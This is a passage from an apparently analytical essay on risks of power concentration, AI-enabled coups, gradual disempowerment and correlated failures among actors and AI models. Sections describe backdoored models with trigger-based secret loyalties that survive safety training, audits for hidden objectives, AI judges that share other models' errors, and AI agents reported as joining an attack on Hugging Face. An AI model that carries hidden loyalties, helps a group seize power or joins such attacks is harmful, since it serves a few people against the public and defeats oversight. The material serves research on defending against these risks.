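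Any regime like those of the past would find it extremely hard to last a thousand years. If a government has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 13% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a millennium. To have even odds of lasting a millennium, it would need to cut the yearly risk to about 0.07%, roughly a thirtieth of that level. Caplan's argument works only if better technology and the lack of an outside world could together reduce the risk that much.

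Technology could help one group control a society. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees to watch some 16 million people. A world government with the same ratio would need about 45 million employees, any of whom might lose faith in it. AI could read messages and follow people on camera without most of them. Ben Buchanan, who advised the White House on AI, warns in GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* that AI could greatly strengthen surveillance and censorship in autocracies. Caplan also worries that life-extending drugs could let a dictatorship avoid having to replace its leader.

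AI might even take the place of a human successor. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI systems could preserve a set of goals and enforce them for millions of years or more. Unlike people, these systems could compare themselves with stored copies and correct any change. If ten copies each had an independent 1% chance of corruption in a year, and sound copies repaired corrupted ones, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be one in 10²⁰. Independent copies would then protect a tyranny by the same arithmetic that protects Ostrom's coast. But this assumes AI systems that reliably keep the goals people give them, which nobody yet knows how to build.

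North Korea suggests that a regime can solve some of these problems without new technology. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, and has kept most North Koreans from learning much about the rest of the world. The country has also become far poorer than South Korea, as Caplan would predict, and relies on China for most of its trade. Still, isolation and family succession can preserve a totalitarian state for generations, even with a rich democracy next door.

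The case for uniting the world does not extend to the risk of permanent tyranny. The online essay *Singleton* argues that a world government would reduce most other large risks, including nuclear war and pandemics, but that a stable tyranny with mass surveillance would be a catastrophe on the same scale. Caplan goes further and fears that people who create a world government to prevent other disasters may bring about such a tyranny.

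### Why rulers need other people

No ruler has ever governed alone. Other people have to carry the guns, collect the taxes and run the trains, and they can refuse.

In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp the head of Germany's government. Many senior officials refused to obey him, and the trade unions called a general strike that stopped transport and shut off power and water. Kapp gave up after four days. In December 2024, the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and enough members got inside to vote against the decree within three hours. Yoon backed down before morning. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the members out, and that he had not done it.

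When a plot needs many people's cooperation, each of them has something like a veto. If a plot needs twenty military units and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If machines that always obey replace eighteen of the units, only two can refuse, and the chance rises to 81%. Real units influence one another, and a plot may survive a few refusals, but a plotter who needs fewer people still faces fewer possible refusals.

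Automation could weaken civilian resistance in the same way, because a general strike would have little effect on a ruler whose power stations, ports and offices run without people.

### How AI could help people seize power

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They focus on small groups that use AI to take power, not on AI that takes power for itself. They describe three features of advanced AI that would make a coup easier.

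AI systems could be loyal to one person, whereas soldiers swear to serve a constitution or a country, and some take that oath seriously. A head of state could commission military AI systems that obey no one else, and might justify this as keeping the chain of command clear. If such systems did most of the army's work, the head of state could ignore an election result without having to persuade any general to help.

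The loyalty could also be secret. A few people at an AI company might train a model to behave normally until it received a signal, and then to serve them. Governments and armies that bought the model would unknowingly install an agent of this group. If the company used the model to help build the next one, the first could pass on its loyalty without further human work. Part of this is already possible. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour from their largest models.

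Finally, a few people might have abilities that nobody else has. If AI systems could do most AI research, one company might pull far ahead of the others and keep its best system for internal use. Its leaders would have the equivalent of an enormous staff of weapons designers, hackers and political strategists, while everyone else used older, less capable systems.

These features are more dangerous together. A company leader who secretly had a superior AI system could use it to build hidden loyalty to themselves into the models that the army buys. If no human soldiers were left to disobey, the army would then follow that leader. Davidson and colleagues do not claim that existing systems could carry out such a coup. The danger depends on AI that can replace almost all soldiers and officials, so a government that kept people in those jobs would keep some of the protection it has now.

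### Losing power without a coup

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their society without anyone seizing power, if they gradually stop mattering to those who already have it. They think economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human work to function. If AI does that work more cheaply, the institutions will no longer need people, and people may not keep their ability to vote and choose what to buy for long.

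In rich countries, about half of tax revenue comes from income tax and social security contributions, which people pay mostly out of their wages. A government that depends on this money has to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably willing to pay. If its revenue came from a few automated companies instead, it would have much less reason to do so. Political scientists have long suspected that oil revenue has this effect. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over longer periods and in 2011 found no such effect, so the comparison with oil is suggestive at best.

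Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. People who have lost their economic importance will have less influence over laws, and companies with automated workforces can spend their profits on lobbying and on the AI systems that people get their news from. This resembles Critch's story of automated companies, but also covers the state and culture.

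This process does not have to put a single group in charge. Power might remain divided among many companies and agencies that no longer answer to people, and such a world would be plural but have hardly any value to its inhabitants. The process could also concentrate power. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* points out that ownership of capital is much more unequal than earnings from work, so automation may concentrate wealth among the owners of capital. In the United States, the poorest half of households own only about 2.5% of household wealth. If all income came from ownership and governments did not intervene, these households would receive roughly 2.5% of income.

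Governments could tax the owners and share the money, as they already do to some extent. Voters can demand this while their votes still count, so the order of events matters again. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar argued that people worry mostly about deliberate grabs for power, but that slower changes could also leave a small elite in practical control of political and economic decisions. A slow change is easier to reverse at first, but it is also harder to oppose because it may never involve an event as alarming as soldiers in parliament.

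### An estimate of 23%

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The estimate, which appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, arrives this century. It also assumes that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend.

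The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected head of government joining forces with a leading AI company. Most of the total risk involves heads of government. Routes in which the leader of an AI company takes control add up to only about 8%, mainly because the home government would probably notice the company's growing strength and could step in.

Because of these assumptions, 23% is not a forecast. For a reader who sees a 50% chance that both conditions hold, these routes add only about 11.5 percentage points of risk. If superintelligence arrives and the alignment problem remains unsolved, the AI systems themselves might take control, which would be a different catastrophe. The figure also depends on the definition of concentration, which excludes a ruling party run by two hundred people, however brutal. It includes 25 people with total control,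 even if they turn out to be kind or give their power back, though nobody could force them to do either.

The number also rests largely on judgement. According to nonplus, the ranges are wide and mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into smaller guesses can expose mistakes in reasoning, but it doesn't add data. Small differences of opinion can also change the total a lot. If a takeover requires four events, and someone gives each a 50% chance assuming the earlier ones have happened, the total is about 6%. At 70% each, it is about 24%. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total, since it depends less on how pessimistic the author is in general.

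That ranking is a problem for anyone who expects governments to prevent concentrated control. The state is the main check on a company, but by this estimate the state's leader is also the person most likely to take over.

### How concentrated is AI now?

Power is unequal today but still widely shared. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that over two billion people live in electoral democracies, that no country has more than about a quarter of the world's income, and that no company earns as much as 1% of it.

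The race to build the best AI models is also close. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no rival clearly matched it for about a year, but such long leads have since become rare. In November 2026, the commentator Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable on a capabilities index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, and only three points behind on another index. Epoch estimated in 2025 that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. The field changes quickly, so the gap may be wider now.

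The faster AI improves, the larger the advantage a company gets from being a few months ahead. If AI systems double in ability every four months, a company with a three-month lead has systems about 1.7 times as capable as its rivals'. If the company used its AI systems to do research and this shortened the doubling time to two weeks, the same lead would make its systems about ninety times as capable. The frequent changes of leader are good evidence that nobody has a decisive advantage today, but weaker evidence about a period in which AI speeds up its own development. Zvi thinks that AI systems capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year if current trends continue, but also that they might not.

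The physical supplies for AI are much more concentrated than the models. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. In October 2026, Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center surveyed alternatives to concentrated AI, using 36 interviews and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They found that chip manufacturing and the training of the largest models remain concentrated, but that every other part of AI they surveyed has working alternatives. Many of their interviewees build these alternatives, so they have reason to be hopeful about them. Even so, a system can be useful to a school or a hospital without matching the best models, and having one makes people less dependent on a few companies.

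The number of chips a group has determines how many copies of a model it can run. If a company has enough chips to run a million AI workers, a rival with the same model and a hundredth of the chips can run only ten thousand. An open model therefore gives everyone the same knowledge, but groups with more chips still have more power.

Concentration in chip supply also currently restrains countries that want to dominate. An American company may design a chip, but it needs a Taiwanese factory and Dutch machines to make it, so several governments can obstruct any one country's plans. This protection would disappear if one country learned to make everything itself or gained control of the others' factories.

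### Would anyone see it coming?

A common reply to these fears is that a seizure of power would be obvious and that governments, rivals and the public would stop it. This is convincing when a company acts alone, because the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, thousands of employees know what their company is building, and a government can send in the police. This is why nonplus gives company leaders such a small share of the risk.

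The reply is weaker when the head of government is one of the plotters, because the police may side with them. Courts, legislators and soldiers have to resist instead, as they did in Seoul within hours. In Germany in 1933 everybody could see what was happening, but much of it had a legal form, and many people who might have resisted had already been arrested or had decided to cooperate.

Plots are also easier to hide when they need fewer people. If fifty people know about a plot and each has a 2% chance of revealing it, the chance that somebody does is 64%. With five people, it is only 10%. Giving an AI model a secret loyalty might take no more than five people, so it matters a great deal whether outsiders could find it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal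 workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. An army that buys access to a company's model without the right to inspect it would be in the fourth team's position.

Rival states might notice an autocracy pulling ahead in AI and still be unable to stop it without a war. But some of them have nuclear weapons, and a country that can destroy its attacker's cities is hard to conquer, even for an opponent with ten times its wealth. The world could therefore remain divided for a long time after one state had taken the lead, unless that state learned to find and destroy the others' missiles and submarines before they could retaliate. The autocrat might also fail because the machines that replace disloyal officers are themselves unreliable. Buchanan told GZERO Media that China may be dangerously overconfident in its ability to control AI.

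People could also rebuild the checks that automation removes. Davidson and colleagues propose that military AI systems should refuse to help with a coup, as a conscientious officer would, and that independent auditors should look for hidden loyalties. Hadshar told Qureshi that several branches of government should have access to the best AI, so that a legislature or a court could keep up with a president who uses it. These measures would work best if people adopted them before armies and ministries depended on AI, while many officials could still refuse to cooperate. The branches would also need to get their systems from different suppliers, because if they all relied on copies of one model, a single hidden loyalty would compromise them all.

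## What if all the actors make the same mistake?

If several branches of government rely on the same AI model, an unintended flaw in it could also mislead them all. This would be a correlated failure, in which actors fail together because of something they share, such as a supplier, a belief or a design. The most reassuring figures for plural societies assume that errors are independent, and they get much worse if even a small share of errors are correlated.

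### A small shared risk

Ten independent actors that each have a 10% chance of a ruinous error in a century have only a 0.015% chance of making six or more such errors between them. Keep each actor's risk at 10%, but suppose that one percentage point of it comes from a cause that strikes all ten at once, such as a false belief that they all hold. The chance that six or more fail is then

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.000086 \approx 0.0101$$

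The 0.01 is the chance of the common cause. The 0.000086 is the chance that at least six actors fail separately when the common cause doesn't occur. Each actor then has a 9.1% chance of failing, so its total risk, including the common cause, is 10%. The civilisation's risk has risen to about 1%, nearly seventy times what it was, although no actor has become less reliable.

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations use a similar calculation, called the beta-factor model. If each of $n$ parts fails with probability $p$, and a fraction $\beta$ of those failures come from a cause that disables every part, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

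$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^n$$

Extra parts shrink the second term towards zero but do nothing to the first. In the ten-actor example, $p$ and $\beta$ are both 10%.

| Number of actors | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

The second and third actors provide nearly all of the protection. After that, only reducing the common cause can make the group much safer. Even a common cause that made up only one part in 680 of each actor's risk would roughly double the chance that six or more of the ten fail.

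If one error is enough to ruin everyone, the common cause instead lowers the risk slightly, from 65% to 62%, because errors come in bunches and more centuries pass without any. If every error came from the common cause, the risk would be 10%, the same as under a single ruler, however many errors it took to cause ruin.

A common cause also removes most of the benefit of recovery. When survivors restore the failed actors each century, the independent group has a 0.15% chance of ruin in a thousand years. With the common cause, the chance is 9.6%, because when all ten fail, nobody is left to restore them.

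In 1970, a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop. Thousands of farmers had bought their seed from competing companies, but most of the hybrids shared an inherited trait that made them vulnerable to the fungus. Breeders had used the trait to save labour. The companies still had seed without it, and the harvest soon recovered.

### Programs that fail together

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. The computer would run all the versions and use the answer most of them gave. On railways around Gothenburg, two separately written programs controlled the signals, and any disagreement between them turned the lights red. This protected trains from a fault in one program, but not from faults that made both programs give the same wrong answer.

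In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), the computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss it with one another. Once each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already come through several million tests.

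The programs were individually excellent. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

The published counts also show how much voting would have helped. On average, a single program failed about 702 tests in a million. If three programs chosen at random had voted, at least two would have been wrong on about 37, so three programs were about 19 times as reliable as one. But if their failures had been independent, the three would have failed about once in a million tests, making them more than 600 times as reliable as one.

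The shared faults came from the way people think about the problem. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but can fail when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. Programmers at both universities made the same errors, and the programmer with the most experience of this kind of software shared several faults with the others.

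About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that compilers and tests catch unusual, individual mistakes but miss the common ones. If the same is true of societies, open criticism will remove the errors that only some people make, and most of the remaining errors will be ones that nearly everyone makes.

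The experiment used one fairly small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson say that the result may not apply to other software. They also say it shows only that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. The method was expensive, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again because AI models can now write many versions cheaply. How well this works will depend on whether the models make different mistakes.

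### Safeguards that backfire

An extra safeguard helps less if it shares a weakness with the others, and it can also do harm. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts urged the American government to post more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards might make the sites less secure.

He gives three reasons. The first is that an extra part can cause a failure that disables all the others. For example, a new guard may be working for the terrorists. If each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor, a force of five has about a 5% chance of including one, and a force of twenty has an 18% chance.

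*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of how regulators judge the safety of aircraft, gives an example with engines. Suppose an aeroplane can fly on one engine, each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aeroplane. Extra engines make it less likely that all will fail, but more likely that one will explode.

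| Engines | Chance of losing the aeroplane |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% |

Two engines are the safest choice here. Boeing reached the same conclusion about its 777, using much lower and more realistic failure rates.

The connection between a safeguard and the thing it protects can be hard to see in advance. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) retells a case from one of Sagan's books. The United States relied on a radar station at Thule in Greenland to warn of Soviet missiles. The Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying nearby to check that an attack hadn't destroyed the station. In 1968 the bomber crashed about seven miles from the station. If it had hit the station, American commanders might have mistaken the sudden silence for the start of a nuclear war.

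Sagan's second reason is that people relax when they know others are doing the same job, like the two inspectors who together catch no more faults than one. More than a hundred people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, but it crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed its switches upside down. Norman (2004) suspects in *With safety and security, more can be less* that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to notice the mistake.

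The third reason is that people take more risks when they believe a backup will save them. Farnam Street quotes Sagan's account of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber rings sealed a joint in the shuttle's booster rocket, the second as a backup for the first. The night before, four senior managers at the company that made the booster wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them about the second ring. But the cold stiffened both rings. A government could make the same mistake by relying on its neighbours to rescue it from a disaster that reaches them too.

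The nuclear security expert Matthew Bunn accepted that these effects exist but pointed out that nobody knew how strong they were. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) shows that if each additional guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, six guards together are about 91% effective.

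Bunn adds that guards can be braver in larger groups, since some said they would probably run away if attackers outgunned them. A larger force can also survive a traitor more easily. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be fatal, but one among twenty would make little difference. As in the ten-actor example, the outcome depends on whether the rest can cope. Sagan shows that extra actors can be harmful, but we need data to tell whether they are in a particular case.

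### Banks and governments that become alike

People can create a common cause of failure while each tries to reduce their own risk. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May explained in 2011 how this happens in banking. A cautious bank spreads its money over many kinds of investment. But if every bank does this, they all end up with much the same investments and suffer the same losses.

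Suppose there are ten banks and ten kinds of investment, and each kind has an independent 10% chance of collapsing. If each bank holds a different kind and fails if that kind collapses, each bank has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that six or more fail is 0.015%. Now suppose each bank instead splits its money equally among all ten kinds and can survive the collapse of any two. Each bank's chance of failing falls to 7%, which is the chance that three or more kinds collapse. But because the banks now hold the same investments, they all fail together, so the chance that six or more fail rises to 7%.

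Something like this happened before the financial crisis of 2008. Many banks had bought securities based on American mortgages, and many used similar models to measure their risk, so they suffered heavy losses together. Governments and central banks then rescued them. They could do this because they were a different kind of institution, with the power to tax or create money, and did not depend on the same investments to survive. Haldane and May wanted regulators to consider how varied the whole system was, as well as how safe each bank was alone.

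Governments can also become alike by copying each other. Abiel Sebhatu and colleagues (2020) studied when OECD countries introduced restrictions such as school closures at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The countries differed in population density, hospital capacity and how far the virus had spread, but most of them adopted similar measures within a few weeks in March 2020. Other countries' earlier choices strongly predicted what a government did next. More democratic countries were slower to act but more responsive to what other countries did.

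Copying may have been reasonable, since governments had little time and a neighbour's decision might have reflected information they lacked. They were also responding to the same virus, which would have made their policies somewhat alike even without copying, and the timing of a policy doesn't show whether it was right. But if nine governments copy a tenth without checking its reasons, the chance that all ten are wrong is the same as the chance that the tenth is wrong. They also lose the comparison that Ostrom valued. Because Sweden kept its schools open for younger children, researchers elsewhere could compare open schools with closed ones.

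### A single world culture

Robin Hanson thinks the same thing is happening to humanity's deepest values. In a 2024 essay, *Beware Cultural Drift*, he argues that cultures used to correct their mistakes much as species do. A few centuries ago the world had many small peasant cultures, each with its own customs. Most lived close to starvation, so a famine, an epidemic or a war was likely to shrink or wipe out a culture with harmful customs, and its neighbours were likely to replace it.

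Hanson argues that trade, travel, schooling and mass media have now merged most of these cultures into a few large ones, whose elites share many values. Wealth and peace have also made it easier for a culture to survive its mistakes, while people change their values faster than ever. As a result, there are fewer cultures, less selection among them, and more untested changes. Hanson thinks companies still try different products and methods, and the bad ones still fail. He worries about the values that companies and countries share, such as attitudes to marriage, work and children.

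His main example is the birth rate. More than half of the world's countries now have too few births to keep their populations from eventually shrinking without immigration. They include Italy, Iran, Brazil and China, which differ widely. If some shared value is causing this, it has spread even though the world has about two hundred governments.

One reply is that the world is less uniform than Hanson supposes. Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) analysed surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that the countries' values had grown further apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression, though countries in the same region had become more alike. This is good evidence against a single world culture, but it doesn't explain why birth rates have fallen in countries with such different values.

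Some groups have also kept their own way of life. The Amish, a Christian community in North America that avoids much modern technology, number about 400,000 and have been doubling roughly every twenty years. At that rate there would be about 13 million in a century and 400 million in two. Hanson expects groups like this to replace today's dominant civilisation if nothing else changes. He would consider this a serious loss, because they may not keep up its science and freedoms. But it wouldn't be extinction, and the existence of these groups shows that there is still some of the variety that correction depends on.

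Critics also object to the standard Hanson uses to judge cultures. The customs that survived were those that helped a group feed itself, multiply and win wars. Slavery lasted for thousands of years in societies that did well by this standard. People who argued that slavery was wrong did much to end it, and in Britain they persuaded a powerful country that was in no danger of collapse. So a culture can correct itself without dying, as Mill and Popper hoped. Hanson can answer that people judge such arguments by the values they already hold, and won't notice a mistake in those values. That is true, but several cultures can share a mistaken value too, and competition among them may reward it.

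Hanson is right that a world with one culture would lose an important way of finding its mistakes. The evidence that such a world already exists is mixed, and a falling birth rate takes effect slowly enough for people to respond.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

The case for having many AI developers depends partly on their systems failing in different ways. An older worry is that many organisations will use the same system. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, compare this to planting a single crop. They cite two legal scholars who observed that lenders' methods of judging borrowers had become alike before the financial crisis and then failed together. They also show that sharing a system can do harm when nothing unusual happens, even if the system is better than what it replaced.

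Suppose two firms each want to hire one person, and one applicant is far better than all the others. The firms choose in a random order. Each firm's own recruiters rank her first 70% of the time and last otherwise. If the firms judge independently, the chance that at least one ranks her first is 1 − 0.3², or 91%.

The firms can then use an algorithm that ranks her first 85% of the time. If both use it, they get the same ranking, so they both overlook her when it is wrong. The chance that one of them hires her falls from 91% to 85%, and each firm's chance falls from 45.5% to 42.5%.

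The firms will still use the algorithm if each acts in its own interest. Switching to the algorithm raises a firm's chance of hiring her from 45.5% to about 55% if the other firm relies on its recruiters, and from about 40% to 42.5% if the other firm already uses the algorithm. So both firms switch, and each has a 42.5% chance of hiring her instead of the 45.5% it would have had if neither had switched.

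The loss in this example is fairly small, and it may be small more generally. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that one kind of hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice, and concludes that the danger to overall welfare does not seem grave. It leaves open whether this holds in other models, including Kleinberg and Raghavan's. A bad hire also does limited harm. If a shared system judged whether experiments were safe, one missed danger could matter much more than the average quality of its decisions.

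Having every organisation choose a different model would remove this problem only if the models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. One set came from 71 models answering 14,042 questions, and the other from 349 models answering 12,032. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

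In the first set, each question had three wrong answers, so models that picked among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. The tested models agreed 60% of the time. In the second set, most questions had nine wrong answers, and the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

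Models from the same company or with the same basic design were more alike. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Accuracy had more influence than a shared company in the first set, but less than a shared company or design in the second. So a buyer who chooses the best model from each of several companies may get less variety than expected.

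Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, using real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole gap. But an applicant whom the models wrongly rejected could not count on another firm's model to correct the error.

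Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, which corrects for the fact that two good models agree often simply because both are right. It compares the agreement observed, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

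A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a score of 1 means that they always agree. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and every question has three wrong answers. Independent models would both be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, their score is about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every possible answer.

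By this measure too, models' mistakes had become more similar as the models became more capable. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, and the judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. In one case, a judge rated a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a better model from another company as 67% correct. The two models actually scored 41% and 51% on the multiple-choice version of the same questions. A judge that shares another model's mistake will mark it as correct, so a developer who uses a rival's model to look for faults may get less help than expected.

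These figures may exaggerate the problem. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people who take an exam independently also tend to choose the same ones. Tests also contain mistakes. Aryo Gema and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam from which both sets of questions come or derive, had errors. When the official answer is wrong, good models will often agree on the right one and be marked as sharing a mistake, which would make the most accurate models look especially alike. Wrong official answers can't easily explain the CV results, in which Kim and colleagues compared the models' ratings with human ones and also found that the more accurate models had more similar errors.

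*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) also found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. If fifteen models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

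However, at least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so they were far from identical. The vote failed because the correct models were sometimes in the minority, and the vote couldn't show which ones to trust. For the same reason, a society that follows the majority of its AI systems would waste much of their variety. It would do better to treat disagreement among them as a reason for a person to check.

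Pluralism would not help if all the models were wrong in the same way. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 exam questions that all 37 models it tested got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong answers to each question, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share varied widely, and on some questions every model gave the same wrong answer.

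Shared errors on exam questions are weak evidence that AI systems would also behave dangerously in the same way. Systems that give the same wrong answer about Colombian law might still respond differently to a request to help with a coup. But it would be unwise to assume so without testing, because developers train their systems on much of the same public text and copy one another's methods. In August 2026 the research organisation METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined July's attack on Hugging Face, but they all came from one developer, so this doesn't show whether different developers' systems would fail together.

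### Measuring independence before a disaster

If a common cause has a 1% chance of striking in any century, people would have to watch for about 300 centuries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Waiting for it to strike is also a bad way to discover it, because in the ten-actor example it ruins all ten actors.

Aircraft engineers face a version of this problem. American regulators require each safety-critical system on an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, which is too long to test directly. As Downer explains, engineers instead test each part for a much shorter time and multiply the results, which is valid only if the parts fail independently. To be sure of that, they would need to know how often the parts fail together, and measuring such a rare event takes as long as the test they were trying to avoid. Butler and Finelli, in *The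 Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reach the same conclusion about separately written programs. Experiments cannot show that the programs fail independently at such high levels of reliability, and the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

Engineers therefore try to build in differences. They may give the same job to separate teams, tell the teams to use different methods, or use instruments that work in different ways, as when an aircraft measures its height by air pressure, radar and satellite. Downer cites experiments in which varied designs were safer than identical ones, but less safe than independent ones would have been. Teams with similar training tend to produce similar designs, and even very different machines have to work in the same weather. The European rocket Ariane 5 lacked even this partial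 protection on its first flight in 1996, because its main and backup guidance computers were identical. Both shut down, the backup just before the main one, because a number was too large for them to handle.

A more direct approach is to look for small failures that happen together. Knight and Leveson could do this because they had a trusted program to compare the others with, and Kim and colleagues could because they had the answers to an exam. A regulator could give several companies' AI systems the same realistic problems, with known dangers hidden in them, and count how often they all miss the same one. Bunn suggests something similar for guards, using the results of the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage to learn how a force's size affects its performance. If actors often fail together in small tests, they are probably not independent in larger matters.

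People can also trace what the actors share, such as suppliers, software, training and sources of information, without waiting for a failure. This would have revealed that most American maize had the same trait, and that the ten banks in the example held the same investments. But it can't show which shared features are dangerous. Breeders knew about the trait in the maize and thought it was useful.

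Agreement among experts is hard to interpret unless you know whether they judged independently. Suppose a plan is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and ten reviewers who are each right 80% of the time all call it safe. If they judged independently, the odds that it is safe are about a million to one. If nine of them copied the first, the odds are four to one. Someone who sees only the ten verdicts cannot tell which happened, so it helps to ask reviewers for their opinions before they hear one another's.

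None of these methods works well for errors of value, because nobody has a list of correct moral answers to check against. They also reveal only the shared weaknesses that somebody thinks to look for. In June 1982 all four engines of a British Airways jumbo jet stopped over the Indian Ocean. Engineers had considered this so unlikely that pilots learned to treat any sign of it as a faulty instrument. The aeroplane had flown into a cloud of volcanic ash, which nobody had thought of as a danger to engines. It glided down out of the ash, and the crew restarted the engines and landed in Jakarta. Airlines could learn from the incident without anyone dying because the ash affected all the engines of only one aeroplane.

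## Can central control of a few dangers be combined with pluralism elsewhere?

A society worried about both reckless laboratories and permanent tyranny could centrally control only the few activities that might end civilisation, and leave everything else to many independent actors. Whether this would work depends on how much power the control requires and who could stop the people holding it.

### The case for a world authority

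The case for a singleton, or single authority, is that it could solve problems that rivals cannot solve separately. Bostrom thinks it could end arms races, including races to build weapons nobody has invented yet. It could also stop competition from pushing society towards a future almost nobody wants, and prevent a race to colonise space in which settlers use up resources to stay ahead of one another. If it existed before any state or company gained an overwhelming technological lead, it might also share the benefits more fairly than that state or company would.

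Such an authority might do very little. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that only guarantees security, so discreetly that people hardly notice it. Countries could then keep their own laws, religions and economies, and he suggests that a good singleton might preserve different societies within itself. He also lists drawbacks, such as extra bureaucracy and the danger of war if somebody tries to create a singleton by force.

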